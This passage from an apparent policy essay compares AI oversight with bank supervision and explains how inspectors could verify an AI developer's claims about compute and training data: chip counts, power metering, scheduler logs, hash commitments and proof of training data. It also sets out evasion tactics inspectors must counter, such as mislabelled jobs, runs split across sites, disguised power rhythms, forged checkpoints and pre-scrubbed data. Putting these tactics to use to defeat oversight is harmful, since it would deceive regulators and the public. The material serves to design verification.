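Being on site gave the supervisors plenty of evidence, but it couldn't make the managers act on it. The case suggests that visitors to an AI developer could ask for a list of earlier findings, with the date of each and the reason it is still open, because old unrepaired faults can show how management handles known problems in a way that new faults can't.

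Switzerland had a similar experience with Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same month. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that the Swiss supervisor had expressed concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has more recently been cutting supervision staff and raising the threshold for enforcement. Seru (2026) warns in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* that these changes could make emerging risks harder to identify.

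### Wirecard: money that nobody had confirmed

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. On 18 June 2020 its auditor, EY, said it could not confirm that the money existed. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the account documents were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after EY's statement.

Wirecard had earlier claimed to keep up to €1 billion at a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported that EY, in its audits for 2016 to 2018, had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the bank directly. Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in those years, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

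The public authorities did no better. The European Securities and Markets Authority found in a November 2020 review that the body responsible for examining Wirecard's accounts had not adequately followed up allegations from the press and whistleblowers. Germany's financial regulator supervised Wirecard's small banking subsidiary but treated the group as a technology company.

An inspector could have spent years at Wirecard's head office reading consistent, well-ordered statements for money that did not exist. To test whether an asset exists, an inspector writes to the independent institution that supposedly holds it, using an address from a source other than the company. The reply should come directly to the inspector, because a copy passed on by the company is much weaker evidence.

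Bank examiners have uncovered false records by checking them with outside companies. In 1999, OCC examiners at the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, contacted the companies that collected payments on its loans. They discovered that the bank, which claimed assets of about $1.1 billion, did not own about $515 million of the loans on its books. The bank had stayed open through repeated examinations before anyone made that check.

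Supervisors do not confirm everything, because it would take too long. The ECB lists confirmation by outside parties as a technique to use where needed. The OCC expects examiners to verify that assets exist when, for example, accounts are persistently out of balance, managers restrict access to the books, or their conduct raises doubts about their integrity. A patient fraudster who keeps the accounts in order and cooperates with examiners might trigger none of these conditions.

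### Whether resident examiners take the bank's side

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes two ways resident examiners could come to favour the bank. They may absorb its outlook, as embedded assessors might at an AI developer, or they may hope for a well-paid job there. The essay accepts that supervision is especially prone to this problem because examiners have wide discretion and do much of their work in secret.

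The best-known evidence that this happens comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems behind the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported excessive deference to banks and a reluctance to speak up. Some interviewees used the word "capture" themselves. Because these accounts came from insiders after a disaster, they show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

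Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. In a larger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this to compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers attributed the state examiners' leniency partly to concern for the local economy and found no support for the idea that they were lenient in order to get jobs in the industry. In a separate 2014 study of regulators' careers, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators left for private firms when enforcement was strict. This fits the theory that banks hire regulators for their expertise better than the theory that they reward leniency.

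Neither study compares resident examiners with visiting ones, so they can't show whether being stationed at a bank makes examiners too lenient. Examiners can also be too lenient for reasons other than personal ties to bank staff. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank attributed some of the delay in supervisory action to pressure from the Fed's own leadership to reduce the burden on banks.

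The essay lists remedies suggested by the researcher Peter Wills, which are hard to evaluate. Examiners would move to another bank at least every five years, wait several years before working for a bank they had supervised, and do more of their work off site. Outsiders would review their judgements. Wills also suggests examining the same issue at several banks at once, so that each team can compare its bank with the others.

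For one year after leaving their agency, senior examiners in the United States are barred by law from working for a bank they examined. The GAO nevertheless concluded in 2019 that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture. Rotating examiners can also leave supervisors knowing less about a bank. After JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades in its London office, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York supervisors had lost knowledge of the bank in a reorganisation, and that planned examinations of the unit responsible never took place.

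There is little direct evidence that any of these measures prevents capture. Separating the people who know the firm from the person who signs the findings, as the ECB does, seems most promising for AI developers because it keeps the knowledge that rotation loses. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual waiting periods for embedded assessors, though mainly to protect the developer's secrets. These may be hard to enforce, since few people have the necessary skills and AI companies want to hire them.

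### Bank supervision as a model for AI

The comparison has become popular, and Anthropic has likened the outside assessors it hosts to resident bank examiners. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, argued for an AI supervisor on the banking model in *The Wall Street Journal* in May, and at more length in the paper *Supervising Risk*. They reason that leading AI developers, like banks, are too complex for fixed rules and change too fast for a one-time approval. Industry fees would fund the proposed supervisor, and its expert staff would have some protection from political pressure.

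*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post opposing the proposal, objects that examiners missed basic errors at the banks that failed in 2023 and that the government can't keep secrets. The first objection is only partly right, because examiners at Silicon Valley Bank reported many faults that went unfixed. The second is stronger for AI than for banks, because leaked weights give away the model, while a leaked loan file harms a few people. One answer is to let supervisors study the weights only on the developer's premises.

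Bank examiners also depend on legal powers that AI assessors mostly lack. *Who Can Say No?* proposes starting with a contract instead and notes that American bank supervision began in much the same way. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion was a threat because a bank needed the others to accept its payments. An AI developer that dismissed its assessors would lose some reputation but could keep training models.

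Another difference is that banks keep accounts in standard forms and supervisors broadly agree on how to measure capital or bad loans, while there is no comparable agreement on how to measure the safety of an AI model. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how AI is already causing this difficulty in finance. A traditional credit scorecard had a short list of factors with fixed weights, and an inspector could trace each factor to a document and ask why the bank used it. Banks now rent AI models that change continuously and do not always give the same answer.

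Bank examiners are having to adapt their methods to AI. In November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging how banks use AI in ordinary business. Its components include testing, record-keeping, internal audit and independent challenge, all of which would apply equally well at an AI developer. Governance is probably the part of bank examination that transfers best, because an examiner can check whether a developer's staff investigated an alarming test result and who decided to proceed, even if experts disagree about what the result means.

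Inspectors could confirm only some of an AI developer's claims with third parties. A bank is easier to check this way because almost everything it owns is somebody else's debt, so a borrower or another bank has a matching record of each loan or deposit. The owner of a rented data centre or a company that sold training data could likewise confirm its dealings with the developer, but there may be nobody to ask about text that the developer collected from the internet. The example developer's 1,000 evaluation runs are even harder to confirm, because the developer holds every record of them unless an outside firm carried some of them out.

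## Claims about compute use

To check a compute claim, an inspector can ask the chip maker and the electricity supplier as well as the data centre's owner. Developers can have a legal reason to understate their compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it puts extra duties on developers of such models. California's frontier AI law of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical means of checking companies' reported figures.

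### Inspecting the data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) describes a procedure for confirming that exported American chips are where they should be. Most of the procedure would also work at a developer's data centre. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

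The inspectors first count the racks. If each rack holds 32 accelerators, the example developer should have 3,125 racks. The inspectors then open racks at random, read the serial numbers and compare them with the inventory and purchase records. If 1% of the chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling from the inventory catches a developer that has fewer chips than it declared, but a developer hiding a training run is more likely to have extra chips. To find undeclared chips, inspectors need to choose racks on the floor and look them up in the records, and to enter rooms that the map labels as storage. They can also ask the chip supplier how many chips it delivered.

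A serial-number sticker is weak evidence that the server it labels is genuine. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore check people's credentials against the names sent in advance, look for tampered labels, and make sure the equipment runs.

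Inspectors can also check compute claims against electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts. If the example developer's chips are similar, its site draws about 100 megawatts and used about 216 gigawatt-hours during the 90-day run. The utility's invoice should show roughly that amount. A much larger bill would suggest undeclared equipment, but a bill of the expected size would show only that the chips were busy. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system's meters provide a second measurement. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors may also need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

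Inspectors can also follow the network cables from a few racks to the switches that connect them and compare the layout with the network diagram. Accelerators that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, which requires fast cabling between racks. A group of racks wired to each other but not to the rest may be a separate cluster. A very fast link out of the building could mean that the site trains models jointly with another site, which the inspectors would then want to see.

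Finally, the inspectors compare the runs that the developer declared with the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. Usage is measured in chip-hours, with one chip-hour being one accelerator for one hour. The example developer's 100,000 chips provided 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. Suppose the log assigns 200 million to the declared run and the other 16 million to repairs, idle time and small experiments. The inspectors can check the log hour by hour against the electricity meters, which the scheduling team doesn't control. If the log lists 5,000 chips as idle on a night when their racks drew full power, the developer has to explain why. The 16 million chip-hours also need explaining, because at 40% of the chips' rated speed they would yield about 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold.

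### Two estimates of training compute

The example developer didn't declare a total for its training compute, but an inspector can work it out from the size of the model and the amount of data. When a dense model processes a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In training, the program also has to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. So, for a dense model:

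training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the example developer, this is 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times the EU threshold and three times California's.

The hardware gives another estimate:

training compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At full rated speed, the accelerators could have delivered 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8×10⁶, or 7.8×10²⁶ FLOP. They don't reach this in practice because they spend time waiting for data and some break down. If everything in the declaration is correct, utilisation was 3.0 ÷ 7.8, or about 39%.

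A utilisation of 39% is plausible. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developers commonly achieve about 50% in training, while utilisation across all kinds of AI work ranges from below 1% to around 90%. A developer with slower code or more breakdowns than usual could easily end up at 39%, but a developer that achieved 45% and used the extra compute for something else could also report 39%. At 45%, the hardware would have delivered 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP, leaving about 5×10²⁵ unexplained. That is five times the EU threshold, though only half of California's, and would be enough to train a second dense model half the size of the declared one on a third as much data.

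Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to 7.8×10²⁴ FLOP at this site. To rule out an undeclared run at the EU threshold, the inspector would have to know the true utilisation to within about 1.3 percentage points. With ten times as many chips, the margin would shrink to 0.13 points. An inspector can therefore use this calculation to detect a large lie about compute, but at a site this big can't use it to rule out every run that the law covers.

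The inspector can narrow the gap by checking the training speed. The declared run averaged 6.4 million tokens per second. If the training log shows long stretches at 7.5 million (45% utilisation), the cluster could have finished in 77 days, and the inspector should ask what happened in the other 13. The inspector could also ask staff to run the training code for an hour and measure its speed. A dishonest developer might add pointless calculations to slow the code down, so someone would also have to read it.

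Two technical details can distort the comparison. Rated speed depends on the number format, and many accelerators are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the developer declared the 16-bit speed but trained in 8-bit, the ceiling doubles and the implied utilisation falls to 19%. Training programs also often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. If a program repeats the whole first pass through the model, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. This raises the total to 4.0×10²⁶ FLOP, so an inspector who reads operation counts from the hardware has to allow for recalculation before suspecting that the developer trained a second model.

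### What the count misses

A site visit covers only one site, and the developer may have rented computing power elsewhere, including abroad. The developer's accounts should show payments to cloud companies, whose billing records list the type of chip and the chip-hours each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing the capacity that cloud companies supply, and rate the effectiveness of these audits as medium. One weakness is that a customer can divide its work among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that a run of 5.8×10²³ FLOP, the amount used for the BLOOM model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

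A developer can also divide a single training run among sites. This used to require very fast links, but newer methods let each site work for longer between exchanges. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The same source reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters in this way, a hundredth of the size of the example developer's model, and that it is unclear whether the methods can scale to the largest runs. An inspector who finds no fast link out of the building therefore can't be sure that the site did the whole run.

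Clusters that appear in no record are even harder for inspectors to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer find it. Cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

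Sites just under that limit are large enough to matter, because 10,000 of the example developer's accelerators at 40% utilisation would pass the EU threshold in 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Sales records help more. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. These estimates allow for governments that hide data centres. A private company would find it harder to hide one, because it has to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers and pay from accounts that an inspector can ask to see.

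Developers also own or rent chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers. They could use some of these chips for training at night, when demand is low, and a chip count would not reveal it. A count would also not reveal a less visible method described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), in which a training program runs on the same chips as the customer service and uses the capacity customers leave spare.

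Much of the work in developing a model now happens outside pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. Both involve a great deal of inference, so on a power meter they can look like running a model for customers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the example developer's model wrote 10¹³ tokens for these purposes, that would add 2×10²⁵ FLOP that the declaration omits. The preamble to the EU's act counts synthetic data and fine-tuning towards a model's compute, and California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Inspectors should ask for the chip-hours of every stage. They should also ask about unreleased models, because a developer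 can use a large private model's answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

Finally, a developer could label a training run in the scheduler log as a hardware test or a weather simulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking whether the labels are plausible, since an AI company that spent $1 billion on weather simulations would look suspicious. For smaller jobs, inspectors can pick some at random and ask to see the code and output. They can also check storage for saved copies of an undeclared model. A model of 5×10¹¹ parameters, half the size of the declared one, takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, and a training run would normally save it many times.

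### Recognising training from power use

During most large training runs, all the accelerators calculate for a moment, exchange results and calculate again, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to follow this rhythm even when its pace drifts. They tested it on simulated data, with a meter for the whole site that took at least two readings a second. When the operator claimed to be running inference and did not try to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

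The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm of training. Only extreme variation in the amount of calculation per step worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

Other researchers have measured individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites two programs that distinguish training from other work. One was 97% accurate using the chip's electric current, and the other was 98% accurate using readings from inside nine types of chip. Both studies included operators who tried to hide training.

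These results are encouraging for inspectors who suspect that chips meant for inference are being used for something else. They may be less useful for checking the example developer, whose chips were supposed to be training, because a detector would correctly report training in that hall whether the chips were training one model or two.

### Ways to extend a visit

Cameras and seals would keep the chip count valid after the inspectors leave by showing whether hardware has been added or removed. They would not show what the hardware calculated. A seal on a server or rack shows whether anyone has opened it, and cameras can film each other so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Most data centres already have security cameras, but no outsider controls them.

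Compute accounting deals with that question. The inspector starts with all the chip-hours available and subtracts those that verified work explains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three versions. The simplest assumes that the developer worked efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

If the inspector assumes 50% utilisation, the example developer's run accounts for 167 million of its 216 million chip-hours, leaving 49 million unexplained. Assuming high utilisation prevents a developer from hiding other work by claiming to be inefficient, but an honest developer whose code is slow would also fail the check. The paper proposes using a rate that is achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it.

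Another version estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw. The third compares each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern that the declared work should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* found no earlier experiment that tested this comparison with sensors outside the chip. Sensor-based methods have sizeable margins of error, so they suit agreements under which a small unexplained share of computing doesn't matter. At the example developer, less than 5% of computing could be enough for a run above the EU threshold.

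Compute accounting only works if the declared run really happened. Inspectors can check this by re-running parts of it. During training, the developer submits a hash commitment for each checkpoint. This is a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Later, the inspectors choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, load the earlier one onto a secure cluster, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later one. Small differences are normal because the hardware introduces slight randomness. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

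Re-running part of the training is slow unless the inspectors have a lot of hardware. If the example developer saved 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals, its cluster took about two hours to get from one to the next. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators would need nine days to do the same work.

A developer could also try to forge the records. It might join the records of two different runs, leaving one false segment that a random sample would probably miss. Inspectors can counter this by running a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. The developer could also write code that appears to train a model but copies in weights prepared earlier, which inspectors could find by reading the code. Requiring random starting weights and a random data order also makes forgery harder. This last defence is more complicated for reinforcement learning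 because the model produces the data during training. Researchers have ideas for countering the tricks they know about, but can't rule out new ones. Related tests could help establish which data a run used.

Network taps would record what enters and leaves a group of servers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a draft design by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It works as follows:

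1. A simple device on the network cable computes hashes of all the traffic. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, while the developer keeps the data.
2. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
3. The developer feeds the data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own data centre, which checks that the data matches the hashes.
4. These computers repeat the calculation that supposedly produced the traffic. Each side trusts a different computer, and no result leaves until the computers agree.

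The design is easiest to apply to inference, where a few hundred accelerators can form a self-contained group with little outside traffic. For training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or read the much faster links inside it, and engineers are still finding out whether that is practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for such a tap but does not cover undeclared clusters. Taps must also be in place when the work happens, so inspectors who arrive after the example developer's 90-day run could use them only for later runs.

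Attestation relies on a secret key built into some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, at the factory. An inspector can send such a chip a random number and have it sign the number with this key, which a replica server or a copied sticker couldn't do. Timing the reply also limits where the chip can be, because signals can't travel faster than light. If a server gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Attesting to what a chip has calculated is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers current systems better suited to tasks on a single chip than to training runs on thousands. An inspector could read the H100's built-in counters of the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed these for debugging rather than to withstand tampering.

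### Readiness and cost

| Method | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Mainly inspectors' time |
| Detecting training from site power | Tested in simulation by Kimpson and colleagues | A modest meter |
| Compute accounting with sensors | Parts of the method still unsolved | Up to one sensor per chip, or fewer with larger errors |
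| Re-running training segments | Needs research and development | A secure cluster |
| Network taps | Draft design | Cankaya aims for under 10%, ideally under 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware |
| Attesting a chip's location | Prototype on the H100 | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Secure metering on the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Unknown |

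At $30,000 per chip, the example developer's accelerators cost $3 billion. Cankaya's target would allow $30 million to $300 million for monitoring them, far more than a team of inspectors would cost.

Researchers disagree about which of these methods to develop. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the technical methods would need years of research, but argued that physical access can often replace them. They thought inspectors could start counting chips within a year, while secure location checks by the chips themselves were at least two years away. Two years later, Nvidia is developing location checks for its newer Blackwell chips, although these may not stop a government determined to cheat.

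*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends building several independent systems, so that cheating can still be caught if one fails. It warns that the chip-based and sensor-based systems can probably be circumvented until much more research is done, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on chips that both sides can trust. Cankaya's draft also argues that total compute is too coarse a measure, because it shows neither which model a developer ran nor for what purpose. That criticism is fair if the aim is to enforce detailed rules on the use of AI, but total compute is the measure an inspector needs to check a legal threshold in FLOP.

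Much of this work assumes the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to deceive a rival government. An inspector visiting one company has an easier task because the chip maker, the electricity supplier and the owner of the data centre are usually separate businesses with little reason to lie for the developer. A chip's counters are also more credible if the developer can't alter them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects companies that cheat to rely mostly on software tricks, which existing security features could in principle prevent. So methods that are too weak for a treaty between the United States and China may be good enough for a site visit.

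### Objections on security and secrecy

Developers can object that monitoring equipment would create a new way to steal their models. A tap on the right cable picks up customers' conversations and possibly the weights. Cankaya answers that only hashes leave the building, and the developer recomputes them to check that the device sent nothing else. The developer would also pass the signal through its own equipment to remove anything hidden in the signal's timing. These precautions seem sound in theory, but nobody has yet tested the complete system against skilled attackers.

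Inspectors' devices could also contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The usual proposal is to keep the devices simple, let both sides examine the design, take apart a random sample, and keep them off the internet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says this would be challenging. It also notes a conflict with ordinary security practice, because taps are useful only if the traffic between chips is unencrypted or the developer shares the key, and either could make the data easier to steal.

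To re-run training, inspectors need the developer's code, data and checkpoints, which are among its most valuable secrets. A secure cluster could do the re-run and report only whether the results matched. This would protect the developer, but if the results didn't match, inspectors couldn't tell a forgery from a technical fault. Seeing intermediate results would let them investigate further, but would also reveal more about the developer's work. As a compromise, the two sides could agree in advance on how much information may leave the cluster, and allow more only after a failed check.

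Several proposals would let a regulator slow down or switch off chips remotely. Some critics worry about who would control the hardware, and many countries would regard such a power as a threat to their sovereignty. An inspector doesn't need it to check a compute claim and can instead look at racks, serial numbers, electricity bills and chip-hour totals. These reveal something about a developer's capacity and efficiency, which competitors would like to know, but not its weights, code or customer data.

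## Claims about training data

An inspector can check most compute claims using totals, but checking a claim about training data may require reading the data and the code that processed it. At about four bytes per token, the example developer's 5×10¹³ tokens take up roughly 200 terabytes. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 50 billion documents.

A developer can make four kinds of claim about its training data: that it came from particular sources, that staff removed certain material, that it never included certain other material, and that the files the inspector sees are the ones the developer used in training. Each claim needs different evidence. A developer could show an inspector a carefully sourced and filtered dataset, describe it accurately, and still have trained the model on a different one.

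### Where the data came from

Developers download web pages, buy text from suppliers, collect it from their own customers and generate it with other models. The inspector checks downloads in the ingestion log, which should list each file's web address, arrival time and hash. Checking purchases requires the licences, invoices and delivery records.

An inspector can trace documents in both directions. The inspector can pick 300 documents at random from the final collection and follow each one back to a log entry or a licence. A document with neither has an unknown origin. The inspector can also start from the invoices and look for each purchase in the data, which can reveal purchases that tracing back from the final collection would miss. If the developer paid for two million textbooks and none appear in the declared collection, staff may have decided against using them, or may have used them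 in a later stage of training that the declaration leaves out.

The token counts in the logs should also add up to the declared total. If the logs show 41 trillion tokens of web text, 5 trillion of computer code and 2 trillion of licensed material, the example developer still has to explain 2 trillion of its declared 50 trillion. Suppliers can confirm their deliveries directly to the inspector, and an independent web archive may have a copy of a downloaded page from about the same date.

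How a developer obtained a copy of a work can matter legally even if training on it is lawful. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup doubted that a company could justify downloading books from pirate sites when it could have bought them. *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets* quotes that ruling in its account of a dispute between authors and OpenAI, which had deleted datasets of pirated books. An inspector would not find such datasets by looking only at current storage, but deletion logs, backups and staff messages might show that they had existed and why staff deleted them. The inspector can also interview the people who collected the data, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that how useful interviews are depends on how well any accomplices can lie.

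### What staff removed

To check that staff filtered out hazardous biology, the inspector needs the filter's code, settings and log, and the files from before and after filtering. The document counts should add up. For example, if staff collected 60 billion documents, then removed 9.95 billion as duplicates and another 50 million with the biology filter, 50 billion should remain. The date of any repair to the filter also matters. If staff fixed a fault on day 15 of the 90-day run, the developer had already trained the model on about 8 billion documents that went through the faulty version.

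These records show that the filter ran, but not that it worked. Such a filter usually relies on a list of terms or on a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document. It can miss hazardous documents and remove harmless ones. If the collection contained 500,000 hazardous documents and the filter caught 98% of them, 10,000 would remain in the training data. If the filter also removed one in every thousand harmless documents, about 99% of the 50 million documents it removed would be harmless. An inspector who read a sample of the removed documents would learn how much harmless text the filter removes, but nothing about what it missed.

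The inspector can measure how often the filter misses hazardous documents by running it on ones that specialists have identified and the developer has not seen. If the filter catches all 300 documents in such a test, its miss rate is probably below 1%, which could still leave up to 5,000 of the 500,000 hazardous documents in the training data. This estimate applies only to hazardous documents similar to those in the test. A filter that works well on English journal articles might miss a Russian forum post or a scanned laboratory notebook.

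Deduplication records help inspectors find surviving copies of documents that the filter removed. Removing a paper does little good if the training data still contains a slightly different version from another website, which the deduplication software treated as a separate document. The inspector can take some of the removed documents and search the remaining data for close matches.

An inspector may also learn from staff messages about faults that the team already knew about. For instance, an engineer might have written that the team relaxed the filter because it was deleting too many medical textbooks. The inspector could then compare the old and new settings and read the documents that got through only after the change.

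### What the data never included

Developers also claim that they never collected certain material, such as customers' private conversations or the questions they later used to test the model. If that is true, there may be no filter log to inspect, because staff had nothing to remove. The inspector can check whether the accounts that collected training data had permission to read the customer database, and whether they ever read it. For further evidence, the inspector has to search the training data.

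One option is to read a random sample. The formula for sampling bank files, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance of finding at least one bad document in *n* draws. An inspector who finds none can use it in reverse, to work out how large the bad share *p* could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 5%, then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *p*, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad documents, is about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to the example developer's 50 billion documents, assuming 750 words per document and a reading speed of 300 words a minute.

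| Random draws, all clean | Upper bound on bad share | Bad documents still possible | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 million | 12.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 million | About 10 working weeks |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 150,000 | About 21 working years |
| 150 million | 0.000002% | 1,000 | About 3,100 working years |

An inspector who read for ten weeks without finding a hazardous document still could not rule out that the training data contained 15 million of them. If the filter had left 10,000 hazardous documents in the data, a sample of 10,000 documents would have only a 0.2% chance of including at least one. A classifier could check far more documents than a person could, but the inspector would have to allow for its errors.

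An inspector is more likely to find bad documents with a targeted search. The inspector can search for the names of dangerous organisms and laboratory techniques, for websites that carry such material, and for sentences from known papers. The inspector can also sample the documents that the filter only just let through. If there are 5 million of these and 10,000 random draws from them are clean, at most about 1,500 of the 5 million are likely to be bad. This bound is much tighter than the same number of draws from the whole collection would give, but it applies only to those 5 million documents.

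Computers can also search an entire collection for known text. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that had never been in OLMo 2's training data, which the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published. They searched about 9 terabytes of it for passages of at least 40 words that matched their candidate documents, and discarded 156 candidates. They acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. Searching the example developer's data would be the same kind of work, but would have to cover more than 20 times as much text.

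Targeted search fails when the inspector doesn't know what to look for. It can also miss translations, text inside images, and documents that use code words or unfamiliar names. A dishonest developer that learned the search terms in advance could remove the matching documents from the copy it shows the inspector. So the inspector should keep the terms secret until the developer can no longer change the files.

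### Linking the data to the model

The developer can use a hash commitment to lock in the contents of its files before training starts, because nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The developer hashes every document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It gives that hash to the inspector or another outsider.

During the visit, the inspector picks document numbers at random. For each, the developer supplies the document and about 36 intermediate hashes, which total just over a kilobyte. The inspector uses them to recalculate the final hash. If it matches the one filed before training, the developer has not altered or replaced the document since then. The inspector still doesn't know whether the developer trained the model on the hashed documents, or on those alone.

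Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to link the two, which they called proof of training data. The developer gives the inspector the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result. This produces a seed.
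2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which the training program uses the documents. Changing one document changes the entire order, which makes it impractical to train on secret data and then construct an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights.
3. The inspector takes about 1% of the documents used between each pair of checkpoints and tests whether the model got better at predicting them at that point.
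4. The inspector measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and re-runs the training for any segment that looks suspicious.

The test in step 3 depends on a temporary form of memorisation. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it better than similar documents held back from training. Choi and colleagues measure the difference as:

memorisation of a document = average error on held-back documents − error on that document

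If the records are accurate, this number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, then gradually fall. The researchers found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a set of models whose developer had released the exact order of the training data.

They then tried to cheat the tests. When they joined the records of two training runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the documents used before it. When they faked checkpoints by averaging real ones, the expected jumps in memorisation were missing. The tests could also detect when a run had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment. These checks used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-runs. For the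 example developer, they would take about 28 hours on its whole cluster, or 117 days on 1,000 accelerators.

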